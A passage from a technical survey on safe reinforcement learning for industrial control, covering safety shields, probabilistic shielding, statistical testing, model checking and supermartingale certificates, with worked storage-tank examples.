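| Letter grid (Jackermeier and Abate) | One agent with 4 moves on 49 squares | 12 letters | About 43 steps to visit 12 letters |
| Simulated warehouse (Jackermeier and colleagues) | One robot that moves, picks up and puts down objects | 5 statements | At most 1,000 steps |
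| Distillation column at Yokkaichi | Two valves | A level target and limits on the valves | More than four years |
| Buildings in the Trane trials | The chillers at two sites | 83 constraints | Three months per site |

The plant controllers in this table did not use temporal logic. The Yokkaichi policy sets only two valves, so some useful plants have no more controls to set than the test environments. Operating time differs much more. At one step per minute, four years take about 2.1 million steps, compared with at most 1,000 in the warehouse. The success rates are also low by industrial standards. A controller that attempts ten tasks a day and completes 95 per cent of them fails once every two days on average.

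The number of statements matters too. When Jackermeier and Abate raised the number of coloured regions in their flat world from 8 to 20, success generally fell. They explain that a training run may never learn to reach one of the regions reliably, so its policy fails every task that includes that region. If each of the 83 Trane constraints became a basic statement, there could be about 10²⁵ combinations of true and false. Engineers can avoid most of this by having the labelling function combine the constraints into one statement, "within all limits", and keeping separate statements for events whose order matters.

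Training time depends mostly on the simulator's speed. Jackermeier and colleagues trained ten warehouse policies in parallel, with 200 million steps each, in about three hours on one graphics card, or nearly 200,000 steps per second in total. The PepsiCo extruder simulator ran a day of production in 30 seconds, which at one decision per minute is 48 steps per second. For a single policy, 200 million steps would take 380 years on the plant itself and 48 days in this simulator, unless engineers ran many copies of the simulator at once.

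These papers on many formulas use grids and simulated robots. Zhao and Campos trained on a simulated tank and a chemical reactor, but each of their policies served one fixed set of goals. The formula-conditioned experiments also control one agent at a time and give the policy correct labels. Jackermeier and colleagues list this reliance on correct labels as a limitation of their method. A plant with twenty vehicles and faulty sensors would therefore be larger than these test environments and would also involve many agents and labels that may be wrong.

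## Blocking unsafe actions during training and operation

A shield can bound how often a policy breaks a safety requirement, a guarantee that policies for large plants and long tasks otherwise lack. It checks only the proposed actions, so nobody has to analyse the policy, and the same shield works for an untrained policy, a trained one and any later replacement.

### Computing a shield for the tank

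It is not enough to check that the next level is within the limits, because a pump that responds late has to start well before the tank is empty. Software therefore treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses the commands, and an opponent chooses everything else, such as customer demand, always in the way that does most harm. The computation has four steps:

1. List every combination of plant state and automaton state, and remove those that already violate the specification.
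2. Remove every state in which the opponent can reach a removed state whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the commands that cannot lead to a removed state.

Suppose customers draw 0, 1 or 2 units from the tank per step, the running pump adds 3, and each command takes effect one step later. The state then has to include the pending command, and

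next level = level + (3 if "on" is pending, otherwise 0) − demand

Levels 1 to 9 with either command pending make 18 combinations. The first pass removes five. With "off" pending, levels 1 and 2 can fall to 0 or below, and with "on" pending, levels 7, 8 and 9 can rise to 10 or above, and a new command would arrive too late to prevent this. A second pass removes nothing, so the other 13 are safe.

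| Pending command | Level | Commands the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3, 4 | On |
| Off | 5, 6 | On or off |
| Off | 7, 8, 9 | Off |
| On | 1 | On |
| On | 2, 3 | On or off |
| On | 4, 5, 6 | Off |

The policy has a choice in only four of the 13 safe states. The state with level 4 and "off" pending shows why the software has to plan ahead. Choosing "off" again leaves the level between 2 and 4 after one step, which is within the limits. But if the level falls to 2, an "off" command is still pending, so customers can empty the tank before the pump starts.

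Alshiekh and colleagues proved that if the plant starts in a safe state and behaves as modelled, a shield built this way always allows at least one action, and no violation occurs. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some plant consistent with the model. The game for their 100-litre hot-water tank had 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second. That shield blocks opening the inlet above 93 litres because the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres.

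Suppose a new customer raises the maximum demand to 3 and nobody updates the model. The tank is at level 5 with "off" pending. The shield allows another "off", customers draw 2 units, and the level falls to 3 with "off" pending, which the shield treats as safe. A draw of 3 then empties the tank.

If the engineers recompute the shield for demand of up to 3, level 3 with "off" pending is no longer safe, which leaves 12 safe states. Each of these now has only one permitted command, so the shield determines every command, whatever the policy chooses. With demand of up to 4, no state is safe because customers can draw water faster than the pump supplies it.

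A draw of 3 from level 8 would have been harmless, but it would have shown that the model was wrong. The proof applies to the plant only until an observation contradicts the model. Engineers should therefore program the shield to raise an alarm when this happens, and keep the plant's interlocks in place to protect against any unsafe behavior afterwards.

### Shields for continuous plants

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) computed shields for systems that combine continuous movement with sudden switches. They divided the range of each quantity into cells and solved the same game on the cells. No algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, which cells the system can reach from a given cell, so they simulated the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and recorded where it went. The simulations can miss a transition,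 so the shield's safety has statistical support but no proof.

The test case for speed was a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion by hitting it. With 3.6 million cells and four sample points per dimension, the software took 19 minutes, while a tool that computes a proven outer bound on the reachable cells took 41 hours. With 900,000 cells, two sample points per dimension were too few, and tests of the resulting shield found an unsafe run.

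They also built shields for three larger models, two of them from industry. The times in the table depend on the number of sample points.

| Model | What the shield must ensure | Cells | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | No collision with the car in front | 1.5 million | 13 to 36 minutes |
| Voltage converter (industrial) | Output within 0.5 volts of 15 volts | 7.0 million | 16 to 79 minutes |
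| Oil pump (industrial) | Oil volume between a minimum and a maximum | 1.1 million | 32 minutes to 5.4 hours |

The oil pump is much like the storage tank. Consumption follows a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds with random deviations, and the pump must stay off for two seconds after it stops.

Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield with a policy that chose actions at random, because a trained policy would seldom have proposed anything dangerous. They found no violations in a million episodes, so the probability of a violation is at most about 5 in a million per episode, with 99 per cent confidence. If an episode lasts two minutes, as in their cost measurements, that limit still allows slightly more than one violation a year.

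Passing such a test does not show that the shield is correct. On a coarse grid of 310,000 cells with two sample points per dimension, the software took 41 seconds to produce a converter shield that passed. With three or four points, the software found more transitions, and no safe strategy existed from the starting state on that grid. The first shield existed only because the sampling had missed those transitions. A finer grid solved the problem.

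### Shielding in training or only in operation

Engineers can use a shield throughout training or add it to a finished policy. The second option suits a policy they cannot retrain, such as one from a supplier. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two and found that policies trained with the shield performed better.

In the cruise-control model, the car had to follow another as closely as possible, so the cost was the accumulated distance between them.

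| Use of the shield | Cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| During training and operation | 6,912 | Not applicable |
| In operation only, random choice among safe actions | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| In operation only, safe action with the lowest expected cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| In operation only, replacements chosen to reduce interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |

The cost was 39 per cent lower when the shield was used during training than when it was added afterwards and replaced blocked actions at random. Choosing the replacements more carefully reduced the difference only slightly. A policy trained without the shield may rely on manoeuvres that the shield later blocks. Without a shield, larger penalties during training reduced the number of violations but did not guarantee safety.

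Training only in a simulator carries no risk of real overflows, but these results are another reason to use the shield there. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the shield in place because, as Alshiekh and colleagues explain, the plant and shield together form another MDP. This requires that the policy can see the shield's state and that the rule for replacing actions stays fixed during training. The algorithm then converges to the best policy among those the shield allows.

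The shield has to stay on after training because the policy may still propose unsafe actions. It may learn to do so if the shield replaces an unsafe action during training but the learner credits the reward to the action originally proposed. Penalising unsafe proposals discourages them but does not guarantee that the final policy will never make them.

### Shields small enough to store and read

A shield with millions of cells is a table too long for any operator to review, and it may not fit in a controller's memory. But neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so their rows can be merged. The tank's 13 safe states, for example, fit into six rows. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) presents a tool that computes a shield by sampling, then merges neighbouring cells into rectangular regions without changing which actions are permitted in any state.

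| Model | Cells | Time to compute | Regions after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk against a deadline | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The water tank has a pump that is on or off and an outflow that varies in a fixed pattern. Unlike the storage tank, it has no random demand.

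The tests were smaller than the 2023 tests. None of the 10,000 runs per model was unsafe, which puts the probability of a violation at no more than about 0.05 per cent per run. The tool also samples random outcomes instead of covering them systematically. For the converter, it used 20 draws per sample point. Twenty draws miss an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent about 82 per cent of the time, although the other points in the cell give it more chances to appear.

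Choosing better variables can reduce the number of cells more than merging does. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, they needed only 1,300 cells. The software took 5 seconds, and merging reduced the cells to 79 regions. This choice of variables required someone who knew that energy was the useful quantity.

In the earlier paper *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) compressed entire controllers that Uppaal Stratego had already trained under a safe strategy. They turned each controller into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. A cruise controller with 5.9 million entries became a tree with 2,713 nodes. When they wrote questions based on the physics of braking, the tree had only 25 nodes, few enough for an engineer to check by hand. A controller for two connected tanks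 shrank from 23,182 entries to a single node, which means it gave the same command in every state.

Removing some of the permitted actions before training can make the trees still smaller. This keeps the controller safe but can make it perform much worse. In one comparison, shrinking the tree from 1,249 nodes to 1,131 raised the accumulated distance between the cars from 4,210 to 14,039.

### When some risk is unavoidable

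A strict shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If any valve in the plant can stick, the shield may block every action. Probabilistic shields allow actions with limited risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a type that compares each action with the safest one available, using a setting δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

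Limiting each action's risk relative to the minimum possible risk does not limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. A task has three steps, and the last carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. At each of the first two, the policy may take a shortcut that carries a further 10 per cent risk. One shortcut brings the total risk to 19 per cent, and two bring it to 27.1 per cent. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits any action with up to twice the minimum risk, so it allows both shortcuts even if the limit for the whole task is 20 per cent.

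A fixed threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over many actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a software library that computes each action's risk on the assumption that the safest possible actions follow. Its sample code sets a limit of 5 per cent over 15 steps. If a new 5 per cent risk is available at every step and the policy always takes it, the probability of a violation within 15 steps is 54 per cent. Even a single action can exceed the threshold, because the shield allows the least risky action when none meets it.

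Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep every policy within a probability limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Suppose chemicals arrive from supplier A or supplier B with equal probability, careless unloading always causes an accident, and the probability of an accident may be at most 0.5. A policy that unloads only A's deliveries carelessly meets the limit, as does one that unloads only B's carelessly. A shield that leaves both policies unchanged must allow careless unloading for either supplier, so it also allows a policy that unloads every delivery carelessly and always causes an accident. This happens because the shield's decision depends only on the current delivery, not on what the policy would have done with one from the other supplier.

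They offer several compromises:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted safely in the situations that did not arise. It leaves every acceptable policy alone but lets some unacceptable ones through.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. It keeps the probability within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a strict shield.
- A constructed shield starts out strict and adds actions from a log, one at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It is safe and allows more than the pessimistic shield, but may need a very large log.

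Engineers can extend a shield while the plant runs, but only between episodes. Extending it mid-episode can break the limit, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself.

### Shields without a complete model

Some recent methods try to do with less than a full model:

| Method | What replaces the full model | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Ranges for the transition probabilities, learned from samples | Safety with high confidence, under the worst probabilities in those ranges |
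| *RECREG* (2026) | A learned model, or only a learned estimate of risk | Guarantees that depend on how accurate the learned parts are |
| Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* | A learned estimate of whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely | Safer training in simulated navigation tasks |

Earlier shields that worked without a complete model typically checked only one or a few steps ahead, a weakness that the third method addresses. In the storage tank example, a shield that checked one step ahead would have allowed the second "off" at level 4.

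The first method has the widest scope because it covers any LTL formula, including liveness requirements. Its shield is proved to admit exactly the policies that meet the required probability in the worst case. Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that sees one run at a time cannot do this, so this shield presumably applies to whole policies. The ranges come from samples, so the impossibility result for formulas about unlimited runs also applies.

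### Conflicting requirements, deliveries and hidden levels

If two requirements conflict, the computation removes every state, and the engineers learn of the conflict before anything runs. Suppose they add a rule to the storage tank that the pump, once started, must run for at least two steps. At level 4 with "off" pending, another "off" lets customers draw 4 units before any water arrives, which empties the tank. "On" commits the pump to adding 6 units, which brings the level to 10 if customers draw none. The computation therefore removes level 4, and customers can bring the tank down to that level from any higher one. Further passes remove all the other states, so the plant needs a larger tank, a smaller pump or a weaker rule.

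To enforce the 30-step delivery deadline as well as the level limits, the shield has to track how long the customer has waited, which increases the number of combinations from 18 to 558. But if a delivery can start only at level 7 or above and other customers draw 2 units on every step, no safe controller can raise the level above 5 once it has fallen there. At level 4 with "on" pending, the shield has to forbid another "on", because the tank would overflow if the customers stopped drawing. No safe controller can then guarantee any delivery deadline, even if average demand leaves plenty of time.

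For a shield to guarantee deliveries, the engineers have to restrict the opponent. They might limit how much customers can draw in any ten steps, or close the other outlets while a delivery is waiting. A physical restriction is better than a limit that exists only in the model, because the latter adds another assumption that might not hold in the plant.

The shield also has to know the level. Suppose the gauge can be wrong by one unit in either direction, and the shield uses only the current reading. A safe shield still exists, but it allows exactly one command at each reading:

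- With "off" pending, it commands "on" at readings up to 5 and "off" above that.
- With "on" pending, it commands "on" at readings up to 2 and "off" above that.

If the gauge can be wrong by two units, no such shield exists. When the gauge reads 5 and "off" is pending, the true level could be 4, where only "on" is safe, or 7, where only "off" is safe. Tracking past readings could narrow the range, but the shield would then need more states.

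Longer delays have a similar effect. If commands take two steps to arrive instead of one, the state has to include two pending commands. Of the 36 combinations, 17 are safe, and each again has only one permitted command. The plant is still safe, but the policy can no longer save energy or serve customers sooner. In a tank with more spare capacity, the same delay would leave the policy some choice.

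### Growth with the number of variables

Building and solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states, according to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). This is efficient for one tank, but ten tanks that share a supply line have 18¹⁰ (about 3.6 trillion) combined states. At the rate Uppaal Coshy processed the bouncing ball's cells, computing their shield would take about 17 years. This estimate doesn't account for the ten pumps having 1,024 joint commands instead of two.

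The shield needs only the quantities that affect safety, which may be far fewer than the policy uses. The hot-water shield, for instance, leaves out the heater's energy consumption. But Brorholt and colleagues warn that leaving out the wrong variable can make a shield unsafe. In the storage tank, the only safe command at level 4 is "on" or "off" depending on the pending command, so a shield without that variable would have no correct rule for that level.

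Engineers can also compute a separate shield for each tank if a contract limits how the tanks affect one another. The contract must also hold under worst-case demand. If each pump can run for only three of every ten steps, it supplies at most 9 units in that time, while customers can draw 20, so no shield exists for any of the ten tanks. Engineers would need to increase supply or limit demand before they could divide the problem.

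Pranger and Könighofer list extensions of shielding to hidden states, continuous quantities and multiple agents, but say that the technique has had few applications in reinforcement learning research. They attribute this to the lack of convenient software and the effort of modelling. TempestPy addresses the software problem by connecting shields to standard training programs, but it generates models automatically only for a set of small grid worlds. For a plant, engineers still have to write the model and the function that converts sensor readings into the model's states.

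## Checking the trained controller

A shield enforces safety requirements on the part of the plant that its model describes. It does not show how often the policy will serve customers on time, and some plants are too large for a shield. Once training stops, the policy is a fixed network that engineers can check directly. If a shield will stay on in operation, they should check the policy and the shield together, because both control the plant.

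| Check | Result | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | A limit on the failure rate, at a chosen confidence | The plant or a simulator, and many runs | Plants of any size, if one failure in a few thousand runs is tolerable |
| Model checking | The satisfaction probability on a model, or a run that breaks the formula | A finite model | Plants with few variables, where rare combinations of events matter |
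| Certificate | A limit on the failure probability, even over unlimited operation | Equations for the plant, including its randomness | Continuous plants with few variables |

### Counting runs without a failure

In a statistical test, engineers freeze the policy, let it operate the plant or a simulator for many runs, and check whether each recorded run satisfies the formula. They draw the starting conditions at random, in the proportions that will occur in the plant. Each run must be long enough to determine whether the formula holds. For the tank, a run might be one eight-hour shift, with a deadline on every delivery.

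If the policy satisfies the formula with probability p in each run, it completes n runs without a failure with probability pⁿ. To claim a success rate above 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need enough runs that a policy with p = 0.999 or less would pass at most one time in 20:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

A test plan that allows no failures needs 2,995 runs, one that allows a single failure needs about 4,700, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network, the number of tanks or the length of the formula, which is why testing is often the only check available for a large plant.

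The engineers have to choose the test plan before they start, and start again from zero if they retrain the policy after a failure. Even then, repeated attempts weaken the result. A policy with a success rate of exactly 99.9 per cent passes the test one time in 20. If a team trains and tests 20 such policies, the probability that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

For a plant that runs continuously, a rate per hour is more useful than a rate per run. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

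T ≥ 3.0 / λ

Safety integrity levels can require a continuously running function to have less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. To show that a controller meets this limit, engineers need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 3,400 years on one machine. A thousand identical machines would take 3.4 years, provided that nobody changed the policy in that time. According to its operator, the distillation column at Yokkaichi has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. Four years is about 35,000 hours, which is enough to show a rate below one failure per 11,700 hours, about 850 times the required limit.

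### What simulation adds

Simulators run fast enough that testing time is no longer a constraint. The PepsiCo extruder simulator, which ran a day of production in 30 seconds, could simulate 30 million hours of production in 14 months, or in about four days with a hundred copies running in parallel.

Engineers can also use a simulator to create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. Suppose the tank can overflow only if the inlet valve sticks, and maintenance records show one stuck valve in 10,000 hours. If the policy mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 stuck valves, the overflow rate is below 1 in 10 million hours. To show that the policy meets this limit, the engineers need 2,995 simulated runs in which the valve sticks and the tank does not overflow. If an overflow can have other causes, they must repeat the test for each one and add up the rates, and the total will omit any cause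 they did not think of.

Simulating more hours does not make up for an error in the simulator. A longer simulation of the Darmstadt heating network would have underestimated the temperature shortfall just as badly. Tests on the plant are therefore still necessary, though they can be much shorter if their purpose is to check the simulator's predictions.

Tests can also miss conditions that are rare today. If a demand pattern occurs in 1 run in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent probability that 2,995 test runs will not include it. The policy could fail every time the pattern occurs and still have a success rate of 99.9 per cent. But if a new customer later makes the pattern common, the test result no longer applies.

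### Model checking the policy

Model checking covers every possible run of a model, including the rare ones. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, outline the usual procedure for a finite MDP. For a policy that is already fixed, it has four steps:

1. The software runs the network once in each state of the product and records the action it chooses.
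2. It keeps only the transitions that can follow those actions. No choices remain, so every transition has a known probability.
3. It finds the groups of states that a run can enter but never leave, and marks those in which the run satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition.
4. It calculates the probability of reaching a marked group, which means solving a system of linear equations.

Take the tank from the discussion of shields, where customers draw 0, 1 or 2 units per step, the pump adds 3, and each command takes effect one step later. Suppose that no shield is in place, and that the trained policy looks only at the level. It commands "on" at level 4 or below and "off" at higher levels. The model checker finds this run:

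| Step | Level | Pending command | New command | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Off | Off | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | Off | On | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | On | On | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | On | Off | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | Off | | |

At step 3 the policy orders more water because the pending command is not among its inputs. If the three demands are equally likely, about 6 per cent of fillings end in an overflow, and testing would readily expose the fault. But if customers draw nothing on only 1 step in 100, overflows occur in only about 6 fillings in 100,000. A test of 2,995 fillings would then find no overflow about four times in five, while the model checker would still produce the same run.

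Abate, Contro and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to check policies for a slippery maze of 20 × 20 squares. Their largest automaton had seven states, so the product of the maze and the automaton had at most 2,800. One policy was supposed to keep returning to two places without falling into a hole, and PRISM calculated that it would succeed with probability 0.83.

In a finite model like this, the size of the network hardly matters, because the software runs it only once per state. The number of variables matters much more. If each variable has ten values, six variables give a million states and ten give 10 billion. At a millisecond per state, checking the network's choices would take 17 minutes for six variables and 116 days for ten.

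Network size becomes a limit when the plant is continuous and each state of the model is a cell. The software then has to determine which actions the network can choose anywhere in the cell, and running the network at a few points is not enough. Many networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. If 50 units could be in either condition within one cell, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Good software rules out most of them without examining each one, or it computes rough bounds on the output, which is quick but may include actions that the network never takes. With smaller cells, fewer units could be in either condition, but there are more cells to check.

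A cell that is too large can make a safe policy look unsafe. Suppose the pump raises the level by at most 0.4 per step, and the policy runs it only below 8.3, so the level never exceeds 8.7. With cells one unit wide, the model must allow both commands throughout the cell from 8 to 9. It therefore includes a run in which the pump is on at 8.9 and the level passes the limit of 9. Because the policy never produces this run, the software can neither prove the policy safe nor find a real violation.

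The engineers can detect such a false alarm by replaying the run in the simulator from the exact level. Here they can remove it by splitting the cell at 8.3. For a network with several inputs, the boundary between "on" and "off" is a curved surface that no grid matches exactly, so the software must keep splitting the cells along it until the proof succeeds or the memory runs out.

### A limit on risk from one function

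A certificate replaces the list of states with a function V that gives each state of the plant a number. In the simplest case the number is a limit on the risk from that state. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, build their method on a known rule with three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every bad state.
- In every other state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

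In symbols, the last condition is

E[V(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ] ≤ V(xₜ)

where xₜ is the state at step t. A quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale, which gives these certificates their name. If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching a bad state from x₀ is at most V(x₀).

To prove the bound, we stop the system after N steps, or as soon as it reaches a bad state. Since V never rises on average, its expected value when the system stops is at most V(x₀). V is at least 1 in the runs that reached a bad state and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is also at least the probability of reaching a bad state within N steps. That probability is therefore at most V(x₀). This holds for every N, so it also holds for an unlimited run.

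Suppose that under some policy the tank's level, measured in small steps, moves down with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. Let

V(x) = 1.5^(x − limit)

At the limit, V is 1. A step down divides V by 1.5 and a step up multiplies it by 1.5, so the expected value after one step is

(0.6 / 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5) · V(x) = (0.4 + 0.6) · V(x) = V(x)

All three conditions hold. Starting ten steps below the limit, the probability of ever reaching it is at most 1.5⁻¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent.

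This calculation allows the level to fall forever, which is impossible in a real tank. Suppose instead that the lowest permitted level is 20 steps below the limit, and the level stays there whenever it would otherwise have moved down. At that level, the expected value of V after one step is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2 times its present value, so the condition fails. This is the correct result, because a level that keeps returning to the middle of the tank is certain, over an unlimited run, to make enough upward moves in a row to reach the limit.

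The engineers can still get a useful bound for a limited time. On average, V rises by at most 0.2 × 1.5⁻²⁰, or 0.00006, per step. Over a shift of 480 steps this adds 2.9 percentage points, so the probability of reaching the limit during the shift is at most 4.6 per cent.

An error in the model can change the result more than the floor of the tank does. If the true probability of an upward move is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the probability of ever reaching the limit, without the floor, is 13 per cent rather than 1.7 per cent. The 1.7 per cent was calculated correctly, but from a model that does not match the real tank.

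### Certificates for deliveries and other long-run requirements

For "eventually" requirements, engineers need a function that measures progress. If the level must fall to a target, V₁ can be the distance to that target. In the example, the distance shrinks by an average of 0.2 per step. Because it starts at 10 and cannot become negative, the level reaches the target in at most 50 steps on average, and therefore with probability 1.

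Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extend this to every LTL formula through an automaton with pairs of state sets, A and B. The automaton accepts a run if, for each pair, the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For the tank's deliveries, A is Waiting and B is Idle. The certificate then has two parts:

- V₀ limits the probability of leaving a chosen region of the product, one that excludes the state Violated.
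- V₁ falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average while a customer waits, never rises on average in states outside both sets, and may rise by a limited amount in Idle. If a customer waited forever inside the region, V₁ would have to become negative, which it cannot.

Together they prove that the tank satisfies both of its requirements with probability at least 1 − V₀(x₀).

The choice of region affects how much the certificate can prove. One example is a random walk that moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49. Starting at 10, it reaches 0 with probability 0.6703. The certificate proves a lower limit of 0.62 when the region ends at 50, 0.66 when it ends at 100, and 0.6702 when it ends at 200. Applying the same method to the negated formula gives an upper limit. For a harder requirement on the same walk, the two limits were 0.80 and 0.81, so a better certificate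 could raise the lower limit only slightly.

To find such functions automatically, researchers write them as polynomials with unknown coefficients and use a solver to search for values that meet every condition. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, using the limit-deterministic Büchi automata described earlier. Their test system has one variable, which starts between 2 and 3 and changes by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. If it passes 100, it stops changing. In a second version, the solver also had to find a controller. All the functions were linear, and every proof established a satisfaction probability of 0.9999.

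| Requirement | Fixed system (seconds) | Controller and certificate together (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 0 or below | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Keep returning to 0 or below | 27.28 | 4.90 |
| Stay at 100 or below until reaching 0 or below | 6.13 | 18.90 |
| Always stay at 100 or below, and reach 0 or below | 27.78 | 46.68 |
| Always stay at 100 or below | 28.60 | 4.04 |
| Reach 0 or below, and at some time be at 100 or below | 172.28 | Not tested |

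The last requirement is no harder to satisfy than the first, since the variable is already below 100 when it starts, but its proof took almost 500 times as long. The way engineers phrase a formula can therefore affect proof time as much as the plant does.

These times are short, but they are for only one variable. The problem Henzinger and colleagues give the solver grows in proportion to the number of automaton states and to the number of variables raised to the degree of the polynomials. With ten variables and quadratic functions, the problem would be about 100 times as large, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the problem's size.

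A search can fail even when the policy is good, because the right function may need a higher degree or no function of the required kind may exist. For example, a level that moves up or down with equal probability is certain to reach any target below it, but the average time is infinite, so no V₁ of the kind above can exist. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents the first rules that avoid this problem for all LTL requirements on systems with countably many states, such as a level counted in whole steps with no upper limit. If such a system satisfies the requirement with probability 1, a certificate exists that proves it. For lower probabilities, a certificate exists that proves a bound as close to the true probability as desired. The theorem does not provide a way to find these certificates, and it does not cover plants with continuous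 quantities.

### Neural certificates

For a plant whose policy is a neural network, polynomials are often a poor fit, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. Training and checking alternate:

1. The program samples states, calculates the expected value of V after one step under the policy, and adjusts the second network wherever a condition fails.
2. A checker divides the whole region into cells and tries to prove the conditions for every point in each cell.
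3. Where the proof fails, the program adds states from that cell to the training data and trains again. Some versions adjust the policy too.

The guarantee comes entirely from the second step. Suppose V falls by 0.02 on average at the centre of a cell, and this decrease can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The condition then holds throughout a cell that extends less than 0.01 to either side. A variable with a range of 10 needs about 500 such cells, and four variables need 500⁴, about 6 × 10¹⁰. A smoother network or a larger margin allows larger cells, so training rewards both. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in model checking.

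Researchers have trained neural certificates for reaching a goal, avoiding a region, doing both, and staying near a target. According to Abate, Contro and colleagues, no method based on data yet produces them for LTL requirements in general. They propose to take the function from reinforcement learning itself. Many learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives the expected discounted return from each state. If the reward is 1 in each accepting state and 0 elsewhere, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They define

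W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(x)

As the policy brings the plant closer to its next reward, the value rises on average and W falls. W is provably a valid certificate if the policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the expected time to the next accepting state never exceeds some limit H.

The problem for plants is how slowly W may fall. Their proof guarantees a fall of only (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step:

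| Expected steps to the next accepting state (H) | Guaranteed fall per step at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000004 |

W ranges from 0 to 100. If a network estimates the value to within 0.1, which is good for reinforcement learning, its error could still hide a fall of 0.001, and the check would then reject a good policy. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the margin shrink more slowly at large H, but it also makes the values harder to learn.

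For automata with general pairs of sets, the first reward design also requires knowing which states the policy can never leave. A second design avoids this requirement by giving a penalty in A and a reward in B, and discounting only on those steps. The reward must exceed the penalty by a factor that depends on the expected number of penalised steps before B. At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 8 for 7 steps and about 650 for 200 steps.

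Abate, Contro and colleagues tested both designs on the slippery maze, with eight formulas and two policies for each. The certificate was valid for every policy that satisfied its formula with probability 1 and invalid for every other policy. They calculated the values exactly from the known probabilities, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test whether learned values are accurate enough. Because a certificate is only valid or invalid, it also did not distinguish a rejected policy that would have succeeded with probability 0.83 from one that would have succeeded with probability 0.02. For a plant in which every policy carries some risk, this method would need to be combined with a function like V₀.

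### Monitoring a certificate during operation

If a certificate is valid, V does not rise on average, and engineers can test this on the running plant. In a plant without randomness, a single step that breaks this condition proves the certificate wrong. With random demand, however, V often rises by chance even if the certificate is valid. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents the first monitor for this case.

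The monitor works like a series of bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each step. After the step, it converts the change in the certificate's value into a score, which is positive if the value rose by more than the condition allows on average, and updates

new wealth = wealth × (1 + stake × score)

The certificate for progress towards a lower level requires an average change of −0.2 per step. An upward move of 1 is 1.2 above this requirement, and a downward move of 1 is 0.8 below it. Dividing these differences by 0.8, so that no score is below −1, gives scores of 1.5 and −1. With a stake of 0.2, an upward move multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a downward move multiplies it by 0.8. As long as upward moves have probability 0.4, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average.

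The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, the probability of an alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the plant runs. This follows from the same theorem as before, because the wealth divided by 20 is never negative, does not rise on average, starts at 0.05 and is at least 1 at the alarm. A certificate with several conditions needs one monitor for each, and the 5 per cent has to be divided among them.

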